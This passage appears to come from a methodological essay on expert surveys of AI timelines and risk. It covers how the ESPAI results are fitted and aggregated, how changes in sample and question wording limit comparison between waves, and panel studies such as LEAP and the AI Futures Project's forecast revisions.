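Here *F*(*t*) is the probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years, *k* sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The analysts choose *k* and θ to make the following sum as small as possible:

(*F*(5) − 0.10)² + (*F*(20) − 0.50)² + (*F*(50) − 0.90)².

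For this respondent, the best-fitting values are about *k* = 1.6 and θ = 15.5 years. The curve then gives 9.4% at 5 years, 50.3% at 20 years and 89.5% at 50 years, close to the stated answers. It also gives probabilities for years the survey didn't ask about, such as 24% at 10 years and 82% at 40 years. The analysts need these to combine answers from people who were asked about different years, and to compare waves, because "in 20 years" means 2042 in one wave and 2043 in the next.

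A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found that when no curve fits all three of a respondent's answers, the fitting rule tends to match two and fit the third poorly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting rule measures only the difference in probability, which is about ten percentage points here. But the respondent had left a one in ten chance of a longer wait, while the curve leaves one in several thousand. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

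The second step combines different people's forecasts. Suppose Ben is the respondent above, Ana expects HLMI much sooner, with a 50% chance within 8 years, and Carl much later, with a 50% chance within 200 years. Ana's and Carl's curves are gamma curves with *k* = 1.

| Chance of HLMI within | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 58% | 82% | 97% | 100% |
| Ben | 24% | 50% | 82% | 98% |
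| Carl | 3% | 7% | 13% | 24% |
| Average of the three | 28% | 46% | 64% | 74% |
| Median of the three | 24% | 50% | 82% | 98% |

AI Impacts uses the average. It starts above the median because Ana's forecast raises it, and ends below the median because Carl's lowers it. The two rules give similar dates for a 50% chance, about 23 years for the average and 20 for the median. But the median reaches 80% in about 38 years and the average in about 147, because by then Ana and Ben are almost certain and only Carl's slow curve is still rising.

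The median in this example is Ben's forecast, and it would stay the same if Carl changed his 200 years to 2,000. Some readers will see that as a strength because one extreme answer cannot distort the result, while others will object that it throws away a real opinion.

Averaging the dates instead of the probabilities works badly. The mean of 8, 20 and 200 years is 76 years, mostly because of Carl's 200. The effect is much larger in the real data. Adamczewski reports that respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing gave a median of 70 years for a 50% chance of FAOL and a mean of about 784,000 years. The mean was so high because AI Impacts had entered 100 million years for each "never".

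### What the reanalysis changed

AI Impacts published Adamczewski's report in December 2024. Ben Weinstein-Raun, who worked on the 2023 paper, announced it in a short AI Impacts post, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. He recommends the report and its code but adds no analysis, so the post and the report count as one reanalysis.

Changing the curve or the fitting rule hardly moved the aggregate forecast, though it improved individual curves, some of them a great deal. Adamczewski tried other standard families, such as the Weibull distribution, and curves of his own design that pass exactly through all three answers. He also tried a fitting rule that penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. He says he does not fully understand why the aggregate changed so little, but suggests that most of the original fits were good enough.

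Replacing the average with the median greatly changed the spread of the forecast, as in the example of Ana, Ben and Carl. For HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations, the median gave lower probabilities in the early years and higher ones later. But the year in which the probability reached 50% stayed very similar for HLMI and FAOL. Adamczewski uses the median in his main result, though he rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low".

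Forecasting researchers have proposed other ways to combine probabilities. A prominent one is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If two people say 1% and 10%, it gives about 3.2%, and if the first person says 0.1% instead, it gives 1.0%. The ordinary average barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%. Adamczewski could not apply the method directly to the survey, because many curves are practically at 0% or 100% in any given year, and a single 0% can make the whole result zero. Capping extreme values made the method usable, but the result then depended heavily on where he set the cap.

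Respondents are split into two camps on FAOL, a deeper problem that no averaging rule solves. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. Few respondents are therefore close to the aggregate of about 50% around that time. A modest change in the size of the camps from one wave to the next could move the date a long way, which is another reason to treat the 48-year fall with caution.

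Combining the answers to HLMI and FAOL changes Adamczewski's headline more than the curves or the median do. He treats the two as versions of one question and gives them equal weight. The resulting forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He argues that readers will remember only one number and that, when the survey offers two, they choose one. Among the first twenty articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint, seven gave at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only HLMI, and one gave both.

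Seven articles are a small sample, but the tendency is plausible, and it means most readers have seen the earlier of two very different dates. It is less clear whether equal weights are the right remedy. The 2023 survey estimated timing in a third way, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. At a constant pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. Grace and colleagues call this a very rough estimate, and progress in separate areas need not add up to a machine that can do everything, so it is only a weak reason to give the HLMI answers more weight.

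Adamczewski analyzed only the 2023 answers, so the fall from 2022 has not been tested with his methods. There are still good reasons to think the HLMI fall is real. Changing the curve family had almost no effect on the 2023 aggregate, and a large effect on the very similar 2022 data would be surprising. Yuen's test is stronger evidence. It compares the years that respondents wrote down, with the extremes removed, without using the fitted curves or the average of probabilities, and it shows a fall of about the same size. The fall among respondents given fixed probabilities therefore does not depend on how AI Impacts drew or combined the curves. The fall probably also holds for those given fixed years, but its size is unknown.

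The direction of the change in the FAOL forecast is fairly well established, but its size is uncertain. The interval from Yuen's test runs from 13 to 62 years, and the published estimate of 48 years depends on where two flat curves cross 50%.

Mixing the two methods can reverse the apparent trend. Comparing the 2022 date of 2060 with Adamczewski's combined 2073 would make the HLMI forecast seem to have moved thirteen years later, when under a single method it moved thirteen years earlier. The same mistake could occur with the 2024 wave, because Adamczewski reports that AI Impacts plans to use his code for future surveys. The code can also reproduce the old method, so a like-for-like comparison is possible, but readers need to know which questions and averaging rule produced a new headline date for 2024 before comparing it with 2047.

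## How changes in sample and wording limit comparison

A result can change between waves because different people answered, because the surveyors asked something different, or because researchers changed their minds. Readers usually assume the last. To separate the three, write *R* for the result of a wave, *B* for what researchers believed at the time, and *H* for the house effect, the lean that a survey's sampling, wording and analysis give to its results. For two waves,

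*R*₂ − *R*₁ = (*B*₂ − *B*₁) + (*H*₂ − *H*₁).

If the house effect is the same in both waves, the last bracket is zero and the trend is correct, however large the effect is. Suppose researchers' real expectation falls from 40 years to 30, and a survey always adds 8 years. The results are 48 and 38, which are both too high, but the 10-year fall is correct. Now suppose the surveyors change their method, and the second survey subtracts 2 years. The results are 48 and 28, and half of the 20-year fall comes from the change in method.

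AI Impacts sometimes repeats a flaw on purpose to keep its survey waves consistent. In the fixed-years framing, most questions use horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years, but the HLMI question uses 10, 20 and 40. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and Grace and colleagues kept it.

### Who answered

In 2022 AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, because it was sharing the email addresses with another survey. Taking half at random makes the sample smaller without changing its mix of researchers. The move to six venues in 2023 could have changed that mix, since some of the added venues cover other specialties.

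Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, about 58% of the total, with the rest. The two groups' 50% dates differed by three months for HLMI and by 6.3 years for FAOL. Of the 36 narrower forecasts they compared, 34 differed by less than seven months. The exceptions were playing all Atari games better than professional testers (4.5 years) and telephone banking (1.3 years).

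The article describes the comparison both as the original venues against the full sample and as the original venues against the new ones. Either way, adding venues moved the HLMI date by at most a quarter of a year and the FAOL date by at most 6.3 years. The published HLMI date fell by 13 years and the FAOL date by 48, so the new venues explain almost none of the HLMI change and little of the FAOL change. The milestones moved by only one year on average, so the venues could matter more for a few of them.

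The 58% is a share of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, including 492 who answered nothing. The check covers only forecasts of dates, so it gives no assurance about answers on extinction or safety research. More importantly, it compares two groups within 2023, so it cannot rule out that the NeurIPS and ICML authors who replied in 2023 differed from those who replied in 2022, either because the conferences had attracted new people or because different kinds of author chose to respond.

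Payment might be one reason for the second of these. The $50 offer raised the response rate in the 2023 pilot, but the pilot didn't measure whether paid respondents held different opinions. AI Impacts also offered a reward in 2022, so the two waves' rewards may differ only in amount. A larger payment should bring in more people with no special interest in the subject, which would make the 2023 sample more representative but less like the 2022 one.

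Completion rates changed more clearly, rising from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023. This does not seem to have affected the main forecasts. In both years, 62% of respondents gave usable answers on HLMI, while 27% did so on FAOL in 2022 and 28% in 2023, so dropout did not reduce the answers to these questions more in one wave than in the other.

Missing answers are a bigger problem for the question about HLMI's long-run effects. AI Impacts asked everyone this question, but only 76% of respondents (559 people) answered it in 2022, compared with 97% in 2023. Among those who answered, the share giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. If all 179 respondents who didn't answer in 2022 would have given less than 10%, the share among all respondents that year would have been 36%, and there would have been no fall. That assumption is extreme, but if 28% of them would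 have given at least 10%, the 2022 share would have been 43%, and the fall would have been half as large.

Response rates fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. These rates are ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that would predict about 10% for an invitation list of more than 20,000. A low rate biases the results only if respondents and non-respondents think differently. To look for signs of this, the team used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia 84% as likely.

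Most of these traits had no significant association with people's answers on HLMI. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of either group. The comparison is reassuring about the level of the 2023 results but less useful for judging the change since 2022, because that depends on whether the same imbalances existed then.

Self-selection could bias the results more with every wave. The invitations described the topic vaguely but linked to past ESPAI surveys, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that more and more researchers already know the series or have taken part in it. Researchers who know that the survey asks about human extinction can decide whether to take part on that basis. Interest in the question is associated with different answers. In 2023, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 9% among people who had thought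 a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it.

The sample also changes as researchers enter and leave the field. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, so at least half had probably not been working in it during the 2016 wave. Newcomers belong in a measure of what the field thinks now, but they make it harder to tell whether researchers changed their minds. Time in the field had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts in 2023, although the groups compared had only 36 to 65 members each, too few to detect a moderate difference. There was a modest difference on risk. Among respondents with at least twenty years in their field, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents.

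### Regional differences

The most persistent difference between groups is regional. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had taken it in North America. In 2016, the Asian group expected it in 30 years and the North American group in 74. In 2023, the Asian group's date was 11 years earlier than that of all other respondents combined. Because the comparison groups differ, these figures do not show how much the gap narrowed. Answers on risk also differed by region. In 2023, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 10% in the Asian group and 5% in the North American and European groups.

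A hypothetical survey shows how such a gap can produce a trend. Each wave has 100 respondents, and everyone in a region gives the same forecast in both waves. The two regional forecasts are gamma curves with *k* = 1.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents with a first degree from Asia | 30 | 60 |
| Respondents with a first degree from North America | 70 | 40 |
| Years to a 50% chance of HLMI, Asian group | 20 | 20 |
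| Years to a 50% chance of HLMI, North American group | 60 | 60 |
| Chance of HLMI within 30 years, average of all respondents | 40% | 51% |
| Years to a 50% chance of HLMI, all respondents | 42 | 30 |

The Asian group gives HLMI a 65% chance within 30 years, and the North American group gives it 29%. In a sample of 100 people from these two groups, the average is 40% with 30 Asian respondents and 51% with 60. That change in the sample moves the aggregate date twelve years earlier, almost as much as the surveys' actual aggregate date moved between 2022 and 2023, even though neither group's forecast has changed. Comparing each region's forecasts separately across surveys would show that only the mix of respondents had changed.

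A change in regional mix is nevertheless a poor explanation for the observed fall of 13 years. With a gap of 11 years, even replacing a sample that had no Asian graduates with one made up entirely of them would move the date by only about 11 years. The gap may have been wider in 2022, but even if it was as wide as in 2016, the Asian share would have had to rise by almost thirty percentage points in fourteen months to produce that fall.

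The steady HLMI date between 2016 and 2022 is less reliable, because the number of authors at the two conferences grew about fivefold in those six years. With a gap of 44 years between regional forecasts, each ten-percentage-point rise in the Asian share would make the aggregate date roughly four or five years earlier. If that share rose, forecasts within each region could have moved later while the aggregate date stayed the same.

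### What the surveyors asked

AI Impacts measured the effect of some wording differences by giving different versions of a question to random groups within the same wave. Because the groups differ only by chance, a clear difference between their answers must come from the wording.

The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings are the best example of how wording limits comparison. In 2023, the date for HLMI was 2057 with fixed years and 2040 with fixed probabilities. This 17-year gap is wider than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 waves. If AI Impacts had used only fixed years in 2023, the date would have been 3 years earlier than the 2022 date of 2060. With only fixed probabilities, it would have been 20 years earlier. Because AI Impacts splits every wave evenly between the framings, much of this effect should cancel when waves are compared.

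The effect of framing cancels fully between waves only if it adds the same number of years in each. In 2023, the fixed-years framing gave a date twice as many years away as the other framing did, which suggests that framing might multiply people's answers. If so, a fall from 20 years to 15 in one framing would appear as a fall from 40 to 30 in the other. Both forecasts would have shortened by a quarter, but one would have fallen by 5 years and the other by 10. A trend in percent would be safer in that case. A single wave cannot show whether the effect adds years or multiplies them.

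The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL were 75 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, so the difference in wording does not simply add a fixed number of years to the forecast. Some of the variation is probably noise, since only 202 people answered the FAOL question in 2022. Until someone explains the gap, neither question can be treated as the single measure of how expectations about human-level AI have changed. A writer can compare answers to either question across waves, but should say which question was used.

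AI Impacts did not test every change in this way. Its page lists changes to "the order and flow of the questions" among the differences from the 2022 wave. Everyone in 2023 received the new order, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of the fourteen months between the waves. Earlier questions can influence later answers. For example, the FAOL question first asks respondents to think of a job that machines will take over last, which may make them more cautious about the date for all jobs. The new order probably had a smaller effect than that, but its size is unknown.

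The added example of safety research was a better-designed change, because only half of the 1,329 respondents in 2023 saw it. The other half saw the old list, so their answers could be compared with those from 2022 even if the example had affected answers. The average answers of the two halves differed by 0.03 standard deviations (*p* = .564), and with groups of that size the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 0.14.

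AI Impacts handled a new version of the extinction question in the same way. It kept the two versions from 2022 and gave a separate random group a third version limited to the next 100 years.

| What the 2023 question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
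| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

The time limit lowered the share giving at least 10% by six points, about two and a half times the standard error. A decrease makes sense because the limit excludes any later catastrophe, but this one was surprisingly small. Either most respondents who expected a catastrophe expected it within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

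The loss-of-control version produced the highest answers in 2023, as it had in 2022, when AI Impacts suggested chance as one explanation. The inconsistency recurred in groups four to nine times as large, which makes chance less likely and an effect of the wording more likely. Neither older version's median changed between 2022 and 2023, but someone who compared the 10% from the loss-of-control version in 2022 with the 5% from the 100-year version in 2023 would wrongly conclude that the estimated risk of extinction had halved.

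Small probabilities may be especially sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who saw example odds for other unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower. AI researchers' answers may depend less on wording because they work with numbers, but nobody has repeated the test in ESPAI.

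Results also depend on whether a survey asks for a worry or a probability. A team at the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded that existential threats were not their main concern (*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). This does not contradict ESPAI, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about something more likely or more immediate. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario.

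### Slower progress in 2023 and 2026

Two results on the pace of AI seem to show a large change of opinion. In 2023, 35% of ESPAI respondents preferred slower progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

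In 2023, AI Impacts asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Of the 675 people who answered, 4.8% chose "much slower", 29.9% "somewhat slower", 26.9% "current speed", 22.8% "somewhat faster" and 15.6% "much faster". The two "slower" answers total about 35%, with a sampling error of about four points either way, so chance in the 2023 sample would not explain a difference of fifteen points or more.

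The sponsor, sample, fielding dates and exact question of the 2026 survey are unconfirmed. Even the year in which respondents answered is uncertain, because news of a survey can appear long after it was fielded, as with the 2024 ESPAI wave. The two results therefore cannot be treated as a trend. Researchers can still test which differences in wording could matter most.

The lack of an option to stop in the 2023 survey matters little. Respondents who wanted a halt could choose "much slower" or "other", and Grace and colleagues excluded 29 "other" answers. Counting all of them as votes to stop would raise the 35% only to 37%.

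Whether the question had a middle option could matter far more. If the 2026 survey asked people only whether they supported or opposed a slowdown, those content with the current speed would have had to pick a side. In the 2023 sample, a majority would have favored slowing if about 57% of the people who chose "current speed" had supported a slowdown instead. A change in the question's format could therefore produce "more than half" without any change of opinion.

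The two surveys also seem to cover different things. Someone could want slower work on frontier systems and faster progress in medical AI, and "global AI progress" includes both. The 2023 instruction to assume that all projects would slow equally also removed a common objection, that a slowdown would only help less careful competitors. If the 2026 question had no such instruction, this objection may have kept some respondents from supporting a slowdown, and the real shift in opinion could be larger than the figures suggest.

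Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026, each with its own wording. The share of American adults who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. The polls also differed in their samples and dates, so wording may not explain the whole range. The public may also react to wording differently from researchers.

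Finally, the "current speed" differs between the surveys. A researcher who wanted AI to advance at its 2023 pace in both years would have answered "current speed" in 2023, but would answer "slower" in 2026 if progress had accelerated since then.

Opinion among researchers has probably also moved toward slowing down since 2023. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. But the signatories were self-selected, and they asked for the means to slow down rather than for a slowdown, so their number doesn't measure how opinion changed between the two surveys. Measuring that change would require asking the 2023 question, word for word, of a sample drawn in the same way.

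## What happens when the same people are asked again

The same people answer each wave of a panel survey, so a different mix of respondents cannot explain a change in their answers. Changes in question wording can still affect the answers, as can the experience of having answered before.

A panel needs fewer people than two separate samples to detect a change, because subtracting each person's earlier answer from their later one removes lasting differences between optimists and sceptics. Let σ be the standard deviation of the answers, *n* the number of people in each wave, and ρ the correlation between a person's two answers. The variance of the average change is 2σ²/*n* for two separate samples and 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n* for a panel. With a correlation of 0.8, a panel of 50 people measures the change as precisely as two separate samples of 250 people each.

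Panels can also reveal individual changes that averages hide. If half the respondents move their date ten years earlier and the other half move theirs ten years later, comparing the averages of two separate samples will show no change.

### The 2019 re-interviews

Zhang and colleagues produced the first such evidence about AI forecasts by writing again to the 2016 respondents, 84 of whom (24%) replied. After exclusions, 49 people remained for the HLMI comparison and 41 for the milestone comparison. The group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 14 years, from 2062 to 2076, but the shift was not statistically significant. The two main tests, which count how often randomly reshuffled answers produce an equally large gap, gave *p* values of .10 and .11.

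With a group this small, the survey could have missed a large change. By a rough calculation, a 14-year shift with a *p* value of .10 implies a standard error of about 8.5 years. The date would have had to move about 17 years to be statistically significant, and about 24 years for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The survey would have had about a one in three chance of detecting a 13-year shift, the size of the fall between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI waves.

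The two framings also gave different results. The table shows the median answers, counted from the date of each survey.

| Question about HLMI | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed probabilities (27 people)** | | |
| Years to a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| Years to a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years to a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| **Fixed years (22 people)** | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
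| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

Respondents given fixed probabilities hardly changed their answers overall (*p* = .86), while those asked about fixed years gave lower probabilities in the second survey (*p* = .026). The drop is more striking because "within 40 years" meant by 2056 in the first survey and by 2059 in the second, so unchanged beliefs would have produced slightly higher probabilities. But the usual correction for testing two framings separately requires a *p* value of .025 or less, so this is weak evidence that some researchers became more sceptical between 2016 and 2019.

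The date moved less between the full 2016 sample and a new one. Analyzing both years the same way, Zhang and colleagues found a date of 2058 for all 2016 respondents and 2060 for their new 2019 sample. The 49 people may have moved their dates later by chance, or veterans may have become more doubtful while newcomers gave earlier dates. The new sample also received a less demanding definition, which could have hidden a shift toward later dates.

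Every milestone task had fewer than ten matched pairs, so the team tested the tasks together and found no significant change in the aggregate forecasts. A separate test of the raw answers in the fixed-probabilities framing found that respondents predicted longer waits in 2019 (*p* = .04). This result is hard to interpret because it is unclear whether returning respondents saw the same wording both times. In a comment on *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), a member of the 2019 team wrote that they got the "exact same question" as in 2016, including on milestones. Yet the paper reports that the team changed the time horizons in the fixed-years milestone questions from 10, 20 and 50 years to 1, 5 and 10. It also describes the 2019 milestones as things "achieved and made public", and states no exception for returning respondents. If they read that wording, they were predicting the date of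 a later event than in 2016.

Opinions about whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity changed less. Among 68 people who answered both times, the average expected outcome was 0.48 in 2016 and 0.47 in 2019, on a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good).

Only 14% of the people who replied had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply. In the 2016 survey, researchers with first degrees from Asia had given much earlier dates for HLMI, so the panel probably lost a disproportionate number of people with short timelines. This cannot explain a change in any one person's forecast, but it makes the panel a poor guide to when the field as a whole expects HLMI.

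The results appeared only in June 2022, two days before AI Impacts opened its own 2022 wave. For that wave, AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them the questions they had answered before instead of a new random set of questions. There are no confirmed within-person results from this second attempt.

### A panel with regular waves

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one survey during the first three waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. LEAP is therefore not a continuation of ESPAI, whose respondents are authors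 at AI conferences.

One comparison group is 60 "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The other is about 1,400 members of the American public, many of whom had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies. The superforecasters' answers show whether skill at prediction leads to different views from expertise in AI, and the public's answers show whether opinion is changing more widely.

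Each wave has five or six forecasting questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves. The Forecasting Research Institute pays experts about $167 per survey and awards prizes for accuracy. It calls the waves monthly, but they have come somewhat less often. The second ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025 (*Wave 2*, 2025), and the eighth opened on 20 April 2026.

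Asking the same people again matters particularly for this panel because its members disagree so much. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty, so replacing some members could change the average forecast considerably.

### The first repeated question

The eighth wave, which closed on 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat a question from the first wave, held in summer 2025. The question is how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and Level 10 is a technology of an epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists divide 100% among the levels.

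In the first wave, experts gave AI a 63% chance of reaching at least Level 8 and, as Murphy and colleagues report, a 32% chance of reaching at least Level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports 70% and 35% for the eighth wave. Most of the seven-point increase in the first figure came from the chance of reaching Level 8 but not Level 9, which rose from 31% to 35%.

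Those figures cover everyone who answered in each wave. The next table includes only people who answered both times, 264 of them experts or superforecasters. It gives the average expected level, which weights each level by the probability a person assigned to it.

| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
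| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Individual forecasts changed more than these averages suggest. The institute found that 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Two separate samples could have shown the small rise in the average, but not these individual changes.

The institute's post gives no margin of error for the change. If individual changes roughly follow a bell curve, the 26% that were larger than one level imply a standard deviation of about 0.9. The panel began with only 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 matched panelists must be experts, which makes the standard error for experts about 0.06. The rise of 0.20 is about three times that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

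Two rounds are not enough to tell which individuals really changed their minds, because someone who answers a hard question a little carelessly will also give different numbers each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that repeated questioning may help separate genuine updating from noise. This takes at least a third round, because careless variation should tend to reverse while a real change of mind should last.

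The title of the institute's post also overstates what the repeated question can show. That question concerns the size of AI's impact by 2040. The post gives no earlier answers to its separate question about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, so readers can't tell whether experts' timelines have moved. In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happened. The institute defined AGI as an affordable commercial system that outperforms highly skilled professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

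### A share of panelists reported as a probability

The institute's first report, from November 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. Critics on an online forum pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose that scenario in 2030.

The probability a panelist gives to rapid progress can differ a great deal from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". Let *p* be that probability, *a* the share they expect to choose "rapid" if rapid progress happens, and *b* the share if it does not. The overall share they should expect is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. A panelist with *p* = 20%, *a* = 80% and *b* = 10% would answer 24%. One with *p* = 40%, *a* = 60% and *b* = 0% would also answer 24%, despite thinking rapid progress twice as likely.

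The institute asked experts to predict the panel's votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but the institute can count votes and reward accurate predictions. It accepted the criticism and corrected its launch post on 25 November and the report by early December. The new text states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. At least one copy of the original report is still online with the old wording.

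Correcting the text could not fix the answers already given. At least one participant admitted misreading the question, and others may have answered with their own probability of rapid progress. The problem affects one of the 18 questions in the first three waves, so it does not undermine the panel as a whole. But if the institute repeats this question, a panelist's answer could change because they have revised their view of either AI or the other panelists.

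### A small team that dates its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters, publishes dated updates to its predictions. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expects the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the team's forecasters now thought the milestone would probably be reached in 2027, unless someone deliberately made development much slower.

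Their main reason was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The team took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a factor that high by November below 4%.

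This revision is unusually informative about why forecasts change. The team had published its expectations in advance, so readers can see that the new evidence surprised the team and judge whether the revision was proportionate. The revision also shows that a forecast can go out of date in less than three months.

The forecasters share a model and relied heavily on the same report, so their agreement should count for much less than the same number of independent opinions. METR's estimate was also uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The team's simpler calculations mostly gave dates in the second half of 2027, but one gave mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues wrote that they had published quickly because of the urgency and might have made modeling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

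In November the team gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Six months earlier, before METR's report, the median LEAP expert had put AGI in 2050. The definitions differ, and only a new round of answers would show how much of the gap comes from timing and how much from lasting disagreement.

### Dropouts, practice and a changing field

Panels often start losing members early. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing LEAP's survey fell by 23% between the first two waves, then by 4%. The first figure seems too high, because 277 experts completed the second wave and only 339 completed at least one of the first three waves. The fall can't have exceeded 18% unless the institute counted the groups differently. By the eighth wave, at least two thirds of the experts and superforecasters from the first wave were still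 answering.

For comparison, Ipsos (2026) reports that its online panel lost an average of 3% of its members a month in 2025. If that rate held, a panel would keep 76% of its members after nine months but a third after three years, the minimum planned life of LEAP.

Dropouts distort a panel's results most when the people who leave would have changed their minds differently from those who stay. Suppose 60 of 100 panelists remain and move their date for HLMI two years earlier, while the 40 who left would have moved it ten years earlier. The panel would show an average shift of two years, but the average for all 100 would have been 5.2 years. Analysts can give more weight to the remaining members who resemble those who left, but this helps only if those who left would have answered as these members did.

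Some members are hard to find again. NIMLAS (2026), a review of why long-running studies lose participants, notes that people who move between waves are difficult to locate, and describes contacting participants between waves to keep their details current. AI researchers may become hard to reach when they change employers, because their work email addresses may stop working. This is less of a problem for LEAP, whose waves are frequent, than for a team returning after three years.

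Taking part can also change how people answer. LEAP's members write down their reasons, and once the institute publishes results, they can compare their forecasts with those of others. Organizers of Delphi studies share answers among experts to build agreement. Between LEAP's first and eighth waves, the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI's impact shrank from 0.36 levels to 0.17. The superforecasters may have responded faster to new evidence, or they may have moved toward the experts after seeing the experts' answers. The public's small change makes it less likely that answering twice was enough to raise the forecasts, but feedback could still have affected the more engaged groups.

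Members who stay also change in other ways and, as SSRS's *Panels They Are a-Changin’* emphasizes, "are not the same people they were" when they joined. A doctoral student may become a professor. An academic may take a job at an AI company, which can shift a comparison between academics and industry even if nobody leaves the panel.

From the start, LEAP's respondents differed from the group the institute had set out to survey. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often work on AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of the target group. Employees of top AI labs made up 8% instead of 18%. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these and other differences and found no meaningful change in the main results. Such weights match the sample to the original target group, which may stop resembling the field as new researchers enter it.

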